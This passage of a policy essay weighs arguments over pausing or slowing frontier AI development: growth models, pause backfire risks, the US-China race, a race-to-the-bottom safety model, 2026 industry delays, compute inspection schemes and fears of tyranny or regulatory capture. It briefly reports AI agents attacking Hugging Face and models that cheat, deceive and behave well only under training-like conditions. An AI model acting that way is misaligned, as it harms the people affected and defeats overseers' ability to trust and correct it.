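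Trammell and Aschenbrenner say much the same, and give the example of encouraging vaccine research while discouraging work that makes it easier to engineer pathogens. They also construct a case in which safeguards improve at a pace that doesn't depend on the rest of technology. In that case, speeding up everything else reduces humanity's chance of survival from fair to zero.

AI probably won't speed up everything equally. It can already write software quickly, but clinical trials still take years and legislatures are no faster than before, so the remedies that depend on them could fall further behind. But Bostrom expects that a superintelligence would help counter new bioweapons and prevent wars if it did what people intended, which would make AI the most important remedy. He may be right, but people would first have to survive building it. This is therefore a reason to hurry only if the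 other dangers are large compared with how much a delay would reduce the risk from AI.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses a model to show how much the order might matter within AI development. In the model's scenario, AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months. If a developer moves computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 51, or from 25 to 14 under a milder assumption, without delaying any AI capability. Rules that also slow new capabilities reduce the risk by less than one further percentage point for the same loss to customers, though slowing down helps more if customers can be asked to give up more. These results are not estimates of the real risk, as Gan says, and a remaining 51 per cent chance of catastrophe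 would be a weak argument for continuing at full speed.

The economists' case for growth is much narrower than Andreessen's. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention his manifesto and write that their paper gives no reason to agree with him if he thinks people should never give up much consumption for safety. In their model, growth saves humanity largely by bringing severe regulation sooner. They recommend narrowly targeted safety measures that do little harm to technology in general. A pause in the largest AI training runs would leave most other research alone but delay any help those models could have given it. The pause would make people safer if the models would have made viruses easier to design before they made vaccines quicker to produce, and less safe if the quicker vaccines would have come first.

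## Whether a slowdown would work or hand the lead to rivals

A pause makes people safer only if it slows the dangerous work and gives researchers time they can use. Some critics of the 2023 letter thought a pause would do neither and might raise the risk. If they were right, Δp in the growth argument would be zero or negative.

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, argued that a pause would probably weaken safety research, make later progress more sudden and drive work to countries with looser rules. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause could go wrong, although in many of his scenarios he favours a short pause late in development.

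### Whether researchers would have anything to study

Belrose argues that engineers make complex systems safe by watching them fail and fixing them. During a pause in 2023, safety researchers could have tested their ideas only on models like GPT-4, which she thinks already behaved well. She compares this with the years before GPT-3 (2020), when researchers had no general-purpose system to study and mostly produced theory. She says very little of that theory helps with today's models.

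In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei agrees that slowing down in 2023 to study the models of that time would have taught researchers little. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks today's models, which can cheat, deceive and attack computers, are "an almost endless gold mine" for researchers. He believes a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk if it gained even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

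A critic could reply that researchers will learn more from next year's models. That will be true every year, including the year before somebody builds a model that nobody can control, so it can't justify never pausing. The argument does support waiting to pause until models misbehave in ways that researchers can study but haven't fixed. The Hugging Face attack suggests that this time has come. Bostrom adds that pausing too early can do lasting harm, because people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped.

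Belrose was also more confident than most supporters of a pause that safety work was going well. Researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which they can't do with a brain. They train it by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts all those numbers to improve the model's score. A secret plan to kill people wouldn't improve the score, so she expected training to remove it. One commenter objected that a model might learn to behave well only in situations like those in training, and that researchers couldn't yet tell such a model from one that behaves well everywhere. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trained by the same basic method. Their attack shows that training can leave behaviour nobody wanted, though not that they had a secret plan.

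### Where the chips and the work would go

Most proposed pauses cover the training of models but not the design of chips. Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys will keep doubling every two and a half years. If so, after a ten-year pause developers could train with 16 times as much computing power for the same money. Researchers call this unused capacity an overhang. Developers would jump to far stronger models, skipping the weaker ones that people could have learned from.

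At the same rate, chips would improve by 15 per cent during a six-month pause and by 32 per cent in a year, so the overhang is a much stronger objection to a long pause than to a short one. Companies might also keep buying chips. If a developer doubled its stock during a one-year pause, its next training run could use about 2.6 times the computing power of its last. A government could limit the jump by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps. Belrose doubts that politicians would lift a pause that carefully, especially with other countries catching up.

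She also expected some of the work to move abroad. Illegal laboratories could rent computers there, and the researchers least worried about safety would take jobs in countries without a pause, whose governments would welcome them. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate, argues that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a badly enforced one puts them behind the others. The largest training runs are harder to move than researchers are, because they need huge numbers of advanced chips. Less work would therefore move abroad under a pause limited to those runs than under a general ban on AI research, though this advantage would shrink as chips got cheaper.

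A national-security exemption would move AI development into secret programmes within the country. Bostrom fears that this would push AI towards destructive uses, weaken democratic oversight and make it easier for a small group to stage a coup. The people working on alignment might also be less competent. Legislators could let the armed forces use existing models but forbid them to train stronger ones. Few defence ministries would welcome that rule, and outsiders would struggle to check whether a classified programme complied with it. If an exemption covered training, a pause might leave the armed forces with the most capable AI in the country.

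These failures can't all happen in full, because a global police state can't be enforcing a pause that half the world ignores. Belrose, who fears both outcomes, thinks an effective worldwide pause is unlikely and that the power needed to enforce one would make it worse than no pause. Each objection applies to a particular kind of pause, and the short one that Bostrom favours would avoid several of them. It would still risk handing the lead to rivals, because a country can lose a narrow lead in a few months.

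### The argument about China

In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all, and concluded that American companies should build as fast as they could. His conclusion needs three premises:

1. The race is close enough for China to overtake if the United States slows down.
2. The winner's lead will last long enough for it to dominate everyone else.
3. Chinese dominance would be much worse than American dominance.

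Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). On that estimate, the United States could lose its whole lead if it alone paused for a year. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the lead is larger, especially when judged by China's ability to push the frontier forward itself. The Substack essay *America First* claims that only one country can produce a frontier model.

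This disagreement is partly about the difference between catching up and overtaking. A company can catch up partly by distillation, which means training its model on a better model's answers, but it can't distil a model that nobody has built. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have access to less capable American models.

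Suppose the lead is nine months and the United States pauses for a year. If Chinese progress doesn't depend on American models, China ends up three months ahead. If half of that progress depends on them, China gains only six months and the United States keeps a three-month lead. Nobody has measured this dependence, and it probably matters as much as the size of the lead.

The gap in chips depends partly on US policy. American officials restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China but allow some under licence, including Nvidia's H200, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Amodei wants tighter limits on chips and the equipment for making them, and protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If these measures work, they will lengthen the American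 lead and let the United States slow down with less risk of losing it. A government that rejects a slowdown because China is too close therefore has a strong reason not to allow sales of advanced chips to China.

The premise that a lead would last is more doubtful. If Chinese companies match American models within a year, an ordinary lead soon disappears. The usual explanation of how a lead could become permanent is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI so quickly that nobody else can catch up. But people would then have the least time to check each new system, so the leader might lose control of it. Anyone who expects a few months' advantage to decide the century for this reason has to take loss of control seriously too. Andreessen, who compared AI to a toaster in dismissing that risk, would have to base his case on ordinary economic and military strength, which a few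 months of delay would affect much less.

Most people in democracies would accept that Chinese dominance would be worse. But an AI that killed everyone would be just as bad whichever country built it. Suppose racing lowers the chance of permanent Chinese rule by five percentage points. If that rule would be as bad as extinction, racing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of extinction by less than five points. If it would be half as bad, the limit is two and a half points.

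### When both sides race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models how much extra danger a race creates. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

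Take two teams that don't know how capable they are, with μ and e both equal to 1. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more than losing. But the team wins half the time anyway, so the cut also costs it ε/2 in extra disasters. The gain and the cost balance at

s = μ / (2e)

which is one half. Both teams give up half their safety, and the race has a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster. The model gives these payoffs:

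| What the teams do | Team A's payoff | Team B's payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay fully safe | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| A cuts safety to 0.82, B stays fully safe | 0.54 | 0.33 | 12% |
| Both race | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

Both teams do twice as well under mutual restraint as in a race, but each can gain a little by cheating. If each team thinks the other's success is at least half as good as its own (e is one half or less), neither gains by cutting safety, even without an agreement.

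Inspection can also remove A's incentive to cheat. Suppose that if B detected the cheating in time, it would start racing too, leaving both with 0.25. A would then do better to stay honest if the chance of detection were above about 15 per cent. That figure is specific to this example, but it shows that inspectors don't have to catch every violation when cheating gains little and a race would be disastrous for both.

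Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the example, the chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent, whether each team knows only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. When everything is public, the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, and the other team won't gain by undercutting it. A longer lead therefore allows more safety, which is the best argument for protecting the American lead over China, although the lead makes people safer only if the leader uses it to improve safety.

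More competitors usually raise the risk too. With five teams instead of two, and nobody knowing how capable they are, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Several American companies are within months of one another, so a single American law could slow that part of the race without China's agreement.

The model also assumes that every team understands the danger and fears it. A government that considers AI almost completely good, as Trump says he does, sees the reward for winning but little of the danger in cutting safety. It would not think an agreement or inspectors worth having, even if the real payoffs were exactly those in the table.

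### What companies did in 2026

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI down later, because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They weren't asking for a slowdown yet, as Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

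OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported. It halted training again in September after further misconduct by its agents, according to the Associated Press. Both pauses followed failures at OpenAI, so they show that a leading company can stop training after something has gone wrong, but they are weaker evidence that companies will stop beforehand.

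Amodei's September essay proposed slowing the whole industry. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly an employee's access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would then seek an agreement with China. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes his possible alternative to an open-ended pause, in which a model that reached a set capability level would have to show specific safety properties before its developer could advance or release it. Such a checkpoint ends once the developer produces the evidence, so it is less likely than an open-ended pause to become a permanent ban, unless nobody can ever produce that evidence. Competing companies may also need an antitrust exemption before they can lawfully agree to slow down.

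Sam Altman agreed that the industry should slow its pace and promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also backed the call. He thought companies could keep new capabilities from the public, but that research was unlikely to slow. Holding back a release would protect people from misuse by customers, but not from accidents like the Hugging Face attack. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Google nevertheless released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports.

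On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* reports that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its safety work fell short. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, while small-scale research continued.

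Anthropic said the delay had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This is some evidence against the claim that companies would waste the time. It is much weaker evidence that the next model will do what people intend, since a company can fix security problems without understanding its models.

The harm from the delay is hard to see so far. Anthropic's shares were about 8 per cent higher in early trading on the day of the announcement, but one morning's trading isn't enough to separate the effect of the delay from that of everything else Amodei announced. Six weeks is about 12 to 23 per cent of his estimate of America's lead over China. America as a whole lost less than that, because Anthropic's competitors kept working.

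Amodei still rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would want a pause that included every relevant country. The answer would show whether rivalry is Amodei's real objection or he would continue AI development even without it.

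Amodei wants a law to slow recursive self-improvement by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next generation. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, during which it may use the model for safety work. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström calls this 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would be enough to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. That reduction depends on his competitors waiting too, which no law requires.

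Even the promise of inspection has been hard to keep. Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in, but Mowshowitz says they haven't given them the full access an employee has, partly because companies have trade secrets to protect. This access matters because an agreement to slow down does little if no one can tell who is keeping it.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, and Romero reports that Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American hegemony. Beijing had some reason for suspicion, because Amodei's plan combines cooperation on safety with export controls meant to keep China behind. Going by the race model, China would be hard to persuade, because a country that expects to lose under an agreement, and fears the winner, has less to gain from signing it than one that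 starts with an equal chance.

The US and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, The Express Tribune reported in *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that month, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue aimed to avoid misunderstandings, share ways to test advanced models, keep human judgment in control and create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

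After the meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Neither this understanding nor the aims Bessent listed would limit the speed of development. A direct channel could still stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI for a deliberate attack. To slow down together, each government would also need a way to detect training runs that the other chose not to report.

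## The fear that restraint needs an all-powerful state

To find hidden training runs, a government needs inspectors with access to other people's computers and the power to act on what they discover. Some opponents of restraint fear that power more than they fear AI. Their argument has four premises:

1. Restraint works only if it binds everyone who could build dangerous AI.
2. Binding everyone takes worldwide surveillance, and force against those who refuse.
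3. Whoever holds such power will abuse it, and nobody will be able to take it back.
4. A permanent tyranny is as bad as human extinction, or nearly so.

The argument can persuade people who take extinction seriously, because they can believe that AI might kill everyone and still think that a state powerful enough to restrain it would be at least as dangerous.

Whether the first premise holds depends on how long the restraint lasts. A six-month pause on frontier AI development has to bind perhaps a dozen companies, most of them in two countries, while a 50-year ban has to cover anyone who might acquire enough computing power in that time.

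### Caplan on how tyrannies end

The economist Bryan Caplan made the most careful version of the argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, eds., 2008). He asks why the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century didn't last. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and fell only because he lost a war. Stalin and Mao were secure in power while millions starved, so economic failure is a poor explanation. Totalitarian rule softened in the Soviet Union and China after they died and their successors were unwilling to keep killing on the same scale.

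Caplan thinks those successors lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A dictatorship can shut out the world, as North Korea has, but it then falls behind its rivals and may become too weak to resist them. A totalitarian world government would face neither problem because it would have no neighbours, so it could stagnate for centuries. New technology, such as brain scans that expose doubters in the ruling party or medicine that keeps the dictator alive, might help it last even longer.

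Caplan doesn't think better surveillance of ordinary people would make much difference, because after Stalin the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He thinks the main political danger is countries merging, and he fears that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the excuse for it. He imagines a world environmental agency slowly acquiring the powers of a government, much as a European trading bloc became the European Union.

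He estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. If those were the only two possibilities, his figures would imply about a one-in-five chance of a world government. He admits that the numbers are guesswork. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

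Caplan also concedes that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is "the lesser evil". But he thinks people usually overestimate the need for such action. His argument therefore still requires an estimate of the danger from AI.

### Thiel on tyranny sold as safety

The investor Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, puts the fear in religious terms. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, he said that people who talk about existential risk should also talk about a "bad singularity", meaning a totalitarian world state (quoted in d'Ancona, *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*). He also told Douthat that "one-world governance" is the default political solution to all these risks, according to Lonsdale's sympathetic account, *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*.

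That autumn Thiel gave four lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the false saviour who in Christian tradition rules the world before its end. According to WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, Thiel thinks the Antichrist will take power because people terrified of nuclear power, fossil fuels and AI will give up their freedom to a man who promises them peace and safety. In the lectures, Thiel named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky as the kind of person he had in mind.

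Frightened people do sometimes accept a strongman who promises safety. But he can make that promise whether the danger is real or imaginary, so Thiel's account doesn't help us tell whether the danger from AI is real. Fortune (2026) complained that he turns a policy disagreement into a cosmic one. The complaint is fair, because no evidence about AI could disprove the claim that a safety researcher is serving the Antichrist.

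Douthat also asked whether such a ruler would use the military and surveillance technology that Thiel invests in, a question that The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* reproduces. Thiel replied that this obviously wasn't what he was doing. But his intentions matter less than who might control the technology later. Thiel makes the same objection to powers that other people want to create for good reasons.

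Andreessen's manifesto expresses the same fear more briefly, listing statism, central planning and Alexandre Kojève's "Universal and Homogeneous State" among the things it opposes. Kojève, a Russian-born French philosopher, thought history was heading towards a single state whose citizens would all recognise one another as equals. Andreessen doesn't explain how slowing AI would bring that state about. He uses Friedrich Hayek's argument that no planner can gather the knowledge spread across an economy. That is a reason not to plan what AI companies produce, but a much weaker reason not to inspect them, because an inspector only has to find out whether a large training run is under way.

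### Bostrom's case for more policing

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) contains the best-known argument for the powers that Caplan and Thiel fear. Bostrom imagines that anybody could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people, would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, for reasons such as hatred or delusion. He hypothesises that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless governments become far better at stopping dangerous individuals and at cooperating with one another.

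The remedy depends on who can do the damage. If individuals can, Bostrom thinks governments may have to watch them. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers intervene. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's output. If only states or other very powerful groups can do the damage, watching ordinary citizens would help little. The world would instead need an authority that could make states keep their agreements. Bostrom mentions AI as one technology that might create this second kind of problem.

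Bostrom says he is not judging whether such powers would be good overall. He warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. But he also warns that a surveillance system would take years to build, while a blog post could reveal a dangerous discovery overnight, so states might have to build the system beforehand and leave it mostly unused. This is the most worrying part of his argument, because anyone who seized power could then use the system for total surveillance.

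The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) also warns against relying too much on governance.

If Bostrom's hypothesis is true, though, people who hate surveillance can't escape it by letting every technology advance, because they would eventually have to choose between devastation and the policing they wanted to avoid. They would therefore have a reason to slow the most dangerous technologies while a government can still do so without watching everyone. For AI, this means acting while the dangerous work still needs a large data centre.

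### What inspectors would have to watch

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a treaty with no end date to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a detailed draft of such an agreement, to be led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4, but people could keep using existing models. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a registered, monitored facility.

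In practice, an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ training operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need 79 years to reach the draft's limit, and 16 would need five. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025, so inspectors could enforce the rule without entering anybody's home.

Officials could record the most advanced chips as they left the factory, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print them. The largest data centres would also be hard to hide, because they use as much electricity as a city.

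Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it is training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would repeat parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. If someone used 1 per cent of a country's registered chips to break the rules, inspecting 300 at random would catch at least one of those chips 95 per cent of the time.

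The method doesn't work on chips that inspectors can't find. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Companies have also sold millions of chips that don't save fingerprints. A treaty would have to require a search for existing chips, and the governments that own the most chips would have to cooperate.

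The second premise is strongest for the parts of the MIRI draft that restrict people rather than chips. The draft would ban research that makes AI training more efficient and have national agencies track researchers in nearby fields. Banning mathematical ideas is more intrusive than inspecting a data centre because it restricts what people may think about and publish. Members could respond to serious violations by seizing chips or, as a last resort, with military strikes on AI facilities.

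Free countries have restricted dangerous knowledge on a small scale. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapon designs as secret as soon as someone thinks of them, even someone outside the government. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after others published similar material. The law didn't turn the United States into a police state, but it covered a narrow subject that few people needed for their work. By contrast, millions of people write software, and ordinary research can produce an idea that makes training AI cheaper.

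### Why a long ban needs more surveillance

The draft bans that research because better methods would eventually make its limits on chips useless. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations with today's methods. Sixteen H100s can do about 2 × 10²³ in a year, which is 5,000 times too few. But researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model of a given quality halves about every eight months. If that continued, 16 chips would be enough after about eight years. If the ban cut the rate of progress to a quarter of that, they would be enough after about 33 years.

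Better chips wouldn't shorten those times, since the limit is on computing power, not the number of chips, but they would make an illegal cluster smaller and cheaper. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but it would eventually cover ordinary office computers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that a pause might last until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware, at which point nobody could govern those models. A government that still wanted to enforce the ban would have to watch people, as in Bostrom's Panopticon.

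So the second premise is false for a pause of a year or two, when inspectors can concentrate on large data centres, but plausible for a ban of several decades. Yudkowsky and Soares need an answer to this because they want to wait a very long time. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity build superintelligence safely. If that means engineering embryos, the ban would have to last at least until the children grew up, and enforcement could become much more intrusive in the meantime.

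### Whether inspectors become rulers

In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, with no state able to veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. In 1957 governments created the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors measure nuclear material and install cameras and seals, but the agency has no police force, and only the UN Security Council can order penalties.

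The IAEA has gained some powers. Inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, and in 1997 the agency's members approved a protocol that gives inspectors wider access. But each state decides whether to accept the protocol, Iran stopped applying it in 2021, and after almost 70 years the agency still governs nobody. Other inspections have ended on schedule. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory and Soviet inspectors beside an American one for 13 years, until both groups left in 2001.

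Thiel or Caplan could answer that the IAEA's inspectors were harmless because they were weak. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and tested a bomb. The system still counts as a success, because only nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963. But if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, an AI treaty with four exceptions might be a disaster. An inspectorate strong enough to allow no exceptions would be more dangerous than the IAEA. Its job would also be harder in one respect, because enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can detect years later, while a finished calculation may leave no trace outside the computer.

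Biological weapons can be developed in an ordinary laboratory, so their history gives some idea of how an AI ban might go. The convention that banned them took effect in 1975 with no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. In 2001 the United States rejected an inspection scheme much milder than intrusive checks of every laboratory in the world, partly to protect its companies' secrets. An AI ban may likewise collapse when it becomes too intrusive, before anyone builds a police state to enforce it, which would ease Caplan's fear but disappoint the ban's supporters.

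There is more reason to fear the powers that governments gain over their own citizens. After the fire at the German parliament in February 1933, an emergency decree suspended civil liberties, and the decree stayed in force until the Nazis lost the war. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 for three wartime purposes. By 1950 officials were using them for 39 purposes, and the government abolished them only in 1952, after a motorist refused to show his to a policeman and a court criticised their use. Democratic governments confined whole populations to their homes during the Covid-19 pandemic, but they had lifted nearly all of those restrictions by 2023.

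These cases support the claim that governments will stretch or abuse emergency powers more than the claim that nobody can take those powers back. British judges and voters were still free to object to identity cards, whereas Hitler had destroyed every opponent at home, so it took foreign armies to remove him. For an AI treaty, it therefore matters who would remain strong enough to resist its enforcers. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would each keep an army, so neither could easily use the inspectors to rule the other. Smaller countries would have less protection if the two acted together.

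A single dominant country would be more dangerous. Bostrom notes that one superpower able to impose safety on everyone could "theoretically" deal with the dangers in his hypothesis. Caplan would see that as a big step towards the world government he fears.

### Comparing the two catastrophes

Suppose restraint cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 per cent to 6 per cent and raises the chance of a lasting tyranny from 2 per cent to 5 per cent. These figures are invented. Let w be the badness of the tyranny divided by the badness of the AI catastrophe. Leaving aside the cost of lost growth, restraint is worthwhile if

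4 > 3 × w

which holds unless the tyranny is more than a third worse than the AI catastrophe. If the two are equally bad, restraint lowers the combined risk from 12 per cent to 11.

Other invented figures give very different limits:

| Case | Chance of AI catastrophe | Chance of lasting tyranny | Restraint is worthwhile if w is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10% → 6% | 2% → 5% | 1.33 |
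| Restraint achieves half as much | 10% → 8% | 2% → 5% | 0.67 |
| Inspectors watch only data centres | 10% → 6% | 2% → 2.5% | 8 |
| Police watch every computer user | 10% → 4% | 2% → 12% | 0.6 |
| AI without restraint also helps tyrants | 10% → 6% | 4% → 5% | 4 |

The value of w depends partly on how long the tyranny lasts. On the impersonal view, a tyranny that never ends could be as bad as extinction. But Caplan's 5 per cent is the probability of a tyranny that lasts at least a thousand years. If humanity has a billion years ahead, a thousand years is one millionth of that time, and a tyranny that eventually falls would be a far smaller loss than extinction.

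On the person-affecting view, w depends on whether people now alive would rather live under the tyranny or die. Most people under Stalin and Mao wanted to go on living, which suggests a w below 1. Caplan writes that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If life under it were worse than no life at all, w would be above 1, with no upper limit. Someone who puts w above 1.33 would reject restraint in the first example even though it lowers the combined risk.

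For anyone who thinks w is 1 or less, the decision depends on how much restraint changes each risk. The starting levels of 10 and 2 per cent don't matter by themselves. We can check the assumed rise in tyranny against Caplan's estimates, which imply that a world government makes lasting totalitarianism about 25 percentage points more likely. To add the three points in the first example, restraint would have to make world government 12 points more likely. It is hard to believe that a two-year agreement to inspect data centres would do that, but much easier to believe that a permanent ban would if governments enforced it on every computer.

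More intrusive enforcement may also reduce AI risk less than its supporters hope. Caplan points out that officials in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence of Hitler's coming invasion. A world police force that secretly built powerful AI for its own use might have nobody willing to warn it that the system was unsafe.

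## The fear that regulation leaves AI to a few companies

Restraint could also concentrate power in private hands. If a government makes demanding rules for AI developers, perhaps only a few large companies will be able to meet them, and those companies will have the best AI with little fear of new competitors. This corporate version of the control argument runs:

1. Obeying a rule costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, and a licence can keep newcomers out altogether.
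2. Large companies therefore gain from strict rules and lobby for them.
3. Officials who depend on those companies for expertise write rules that suit them.
4. The result is a cartel that the state protects.

Suppose a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year. A start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half of it on compliance. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*), would spend about 0.015 per cent. If the law drove away enough small rivals to raise Anthropic's revenue by a tenth of 1 per cent, that would be an extra $65 million a year. A large company can therefore profit from a rule it has to obey, but only if the rule also binds its smaller competitors.

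### Baptists, bootleggers and Little Tech

The economist Bruce Yandle described the alliance behind such rules in 1983. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday sales of alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and this gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the ban. Bootleggers liked the ban because they made money while their legal competitors were closed for the day.

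In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen casts people who fear extinction as the Baptists and AI chief executives as the bootleggers, who want "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". He thinks the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right. He had some grounds for suspicion. A few weeks earlier, Sam Altman had urged a Senate subcommittee to regulate AI, as Shin (2023) recalls in *Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, but said the rules shouldn't burden small companies or open-source projects.

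The best historical support for the fear comes from airline licensing. From 1938 to 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states. It never licensed a new major airline, although dozens of companies applied. After Congress ended the system, new airlines entered the market and fares fell.

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) turned the argument into a political programme for start-ups, which they call "Little Tech". They argue that successful start-ups become incumbents, then use regulation to "pull the rope ladder up behind them", and that economies stagnate as a result. But they also complain that regulators stop big companies from buying start-ups. Such a sale pays the start-up's investors and removes a competitor, so the programme protects those investors even when that reduces competition.

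### The accusation against Anthropic

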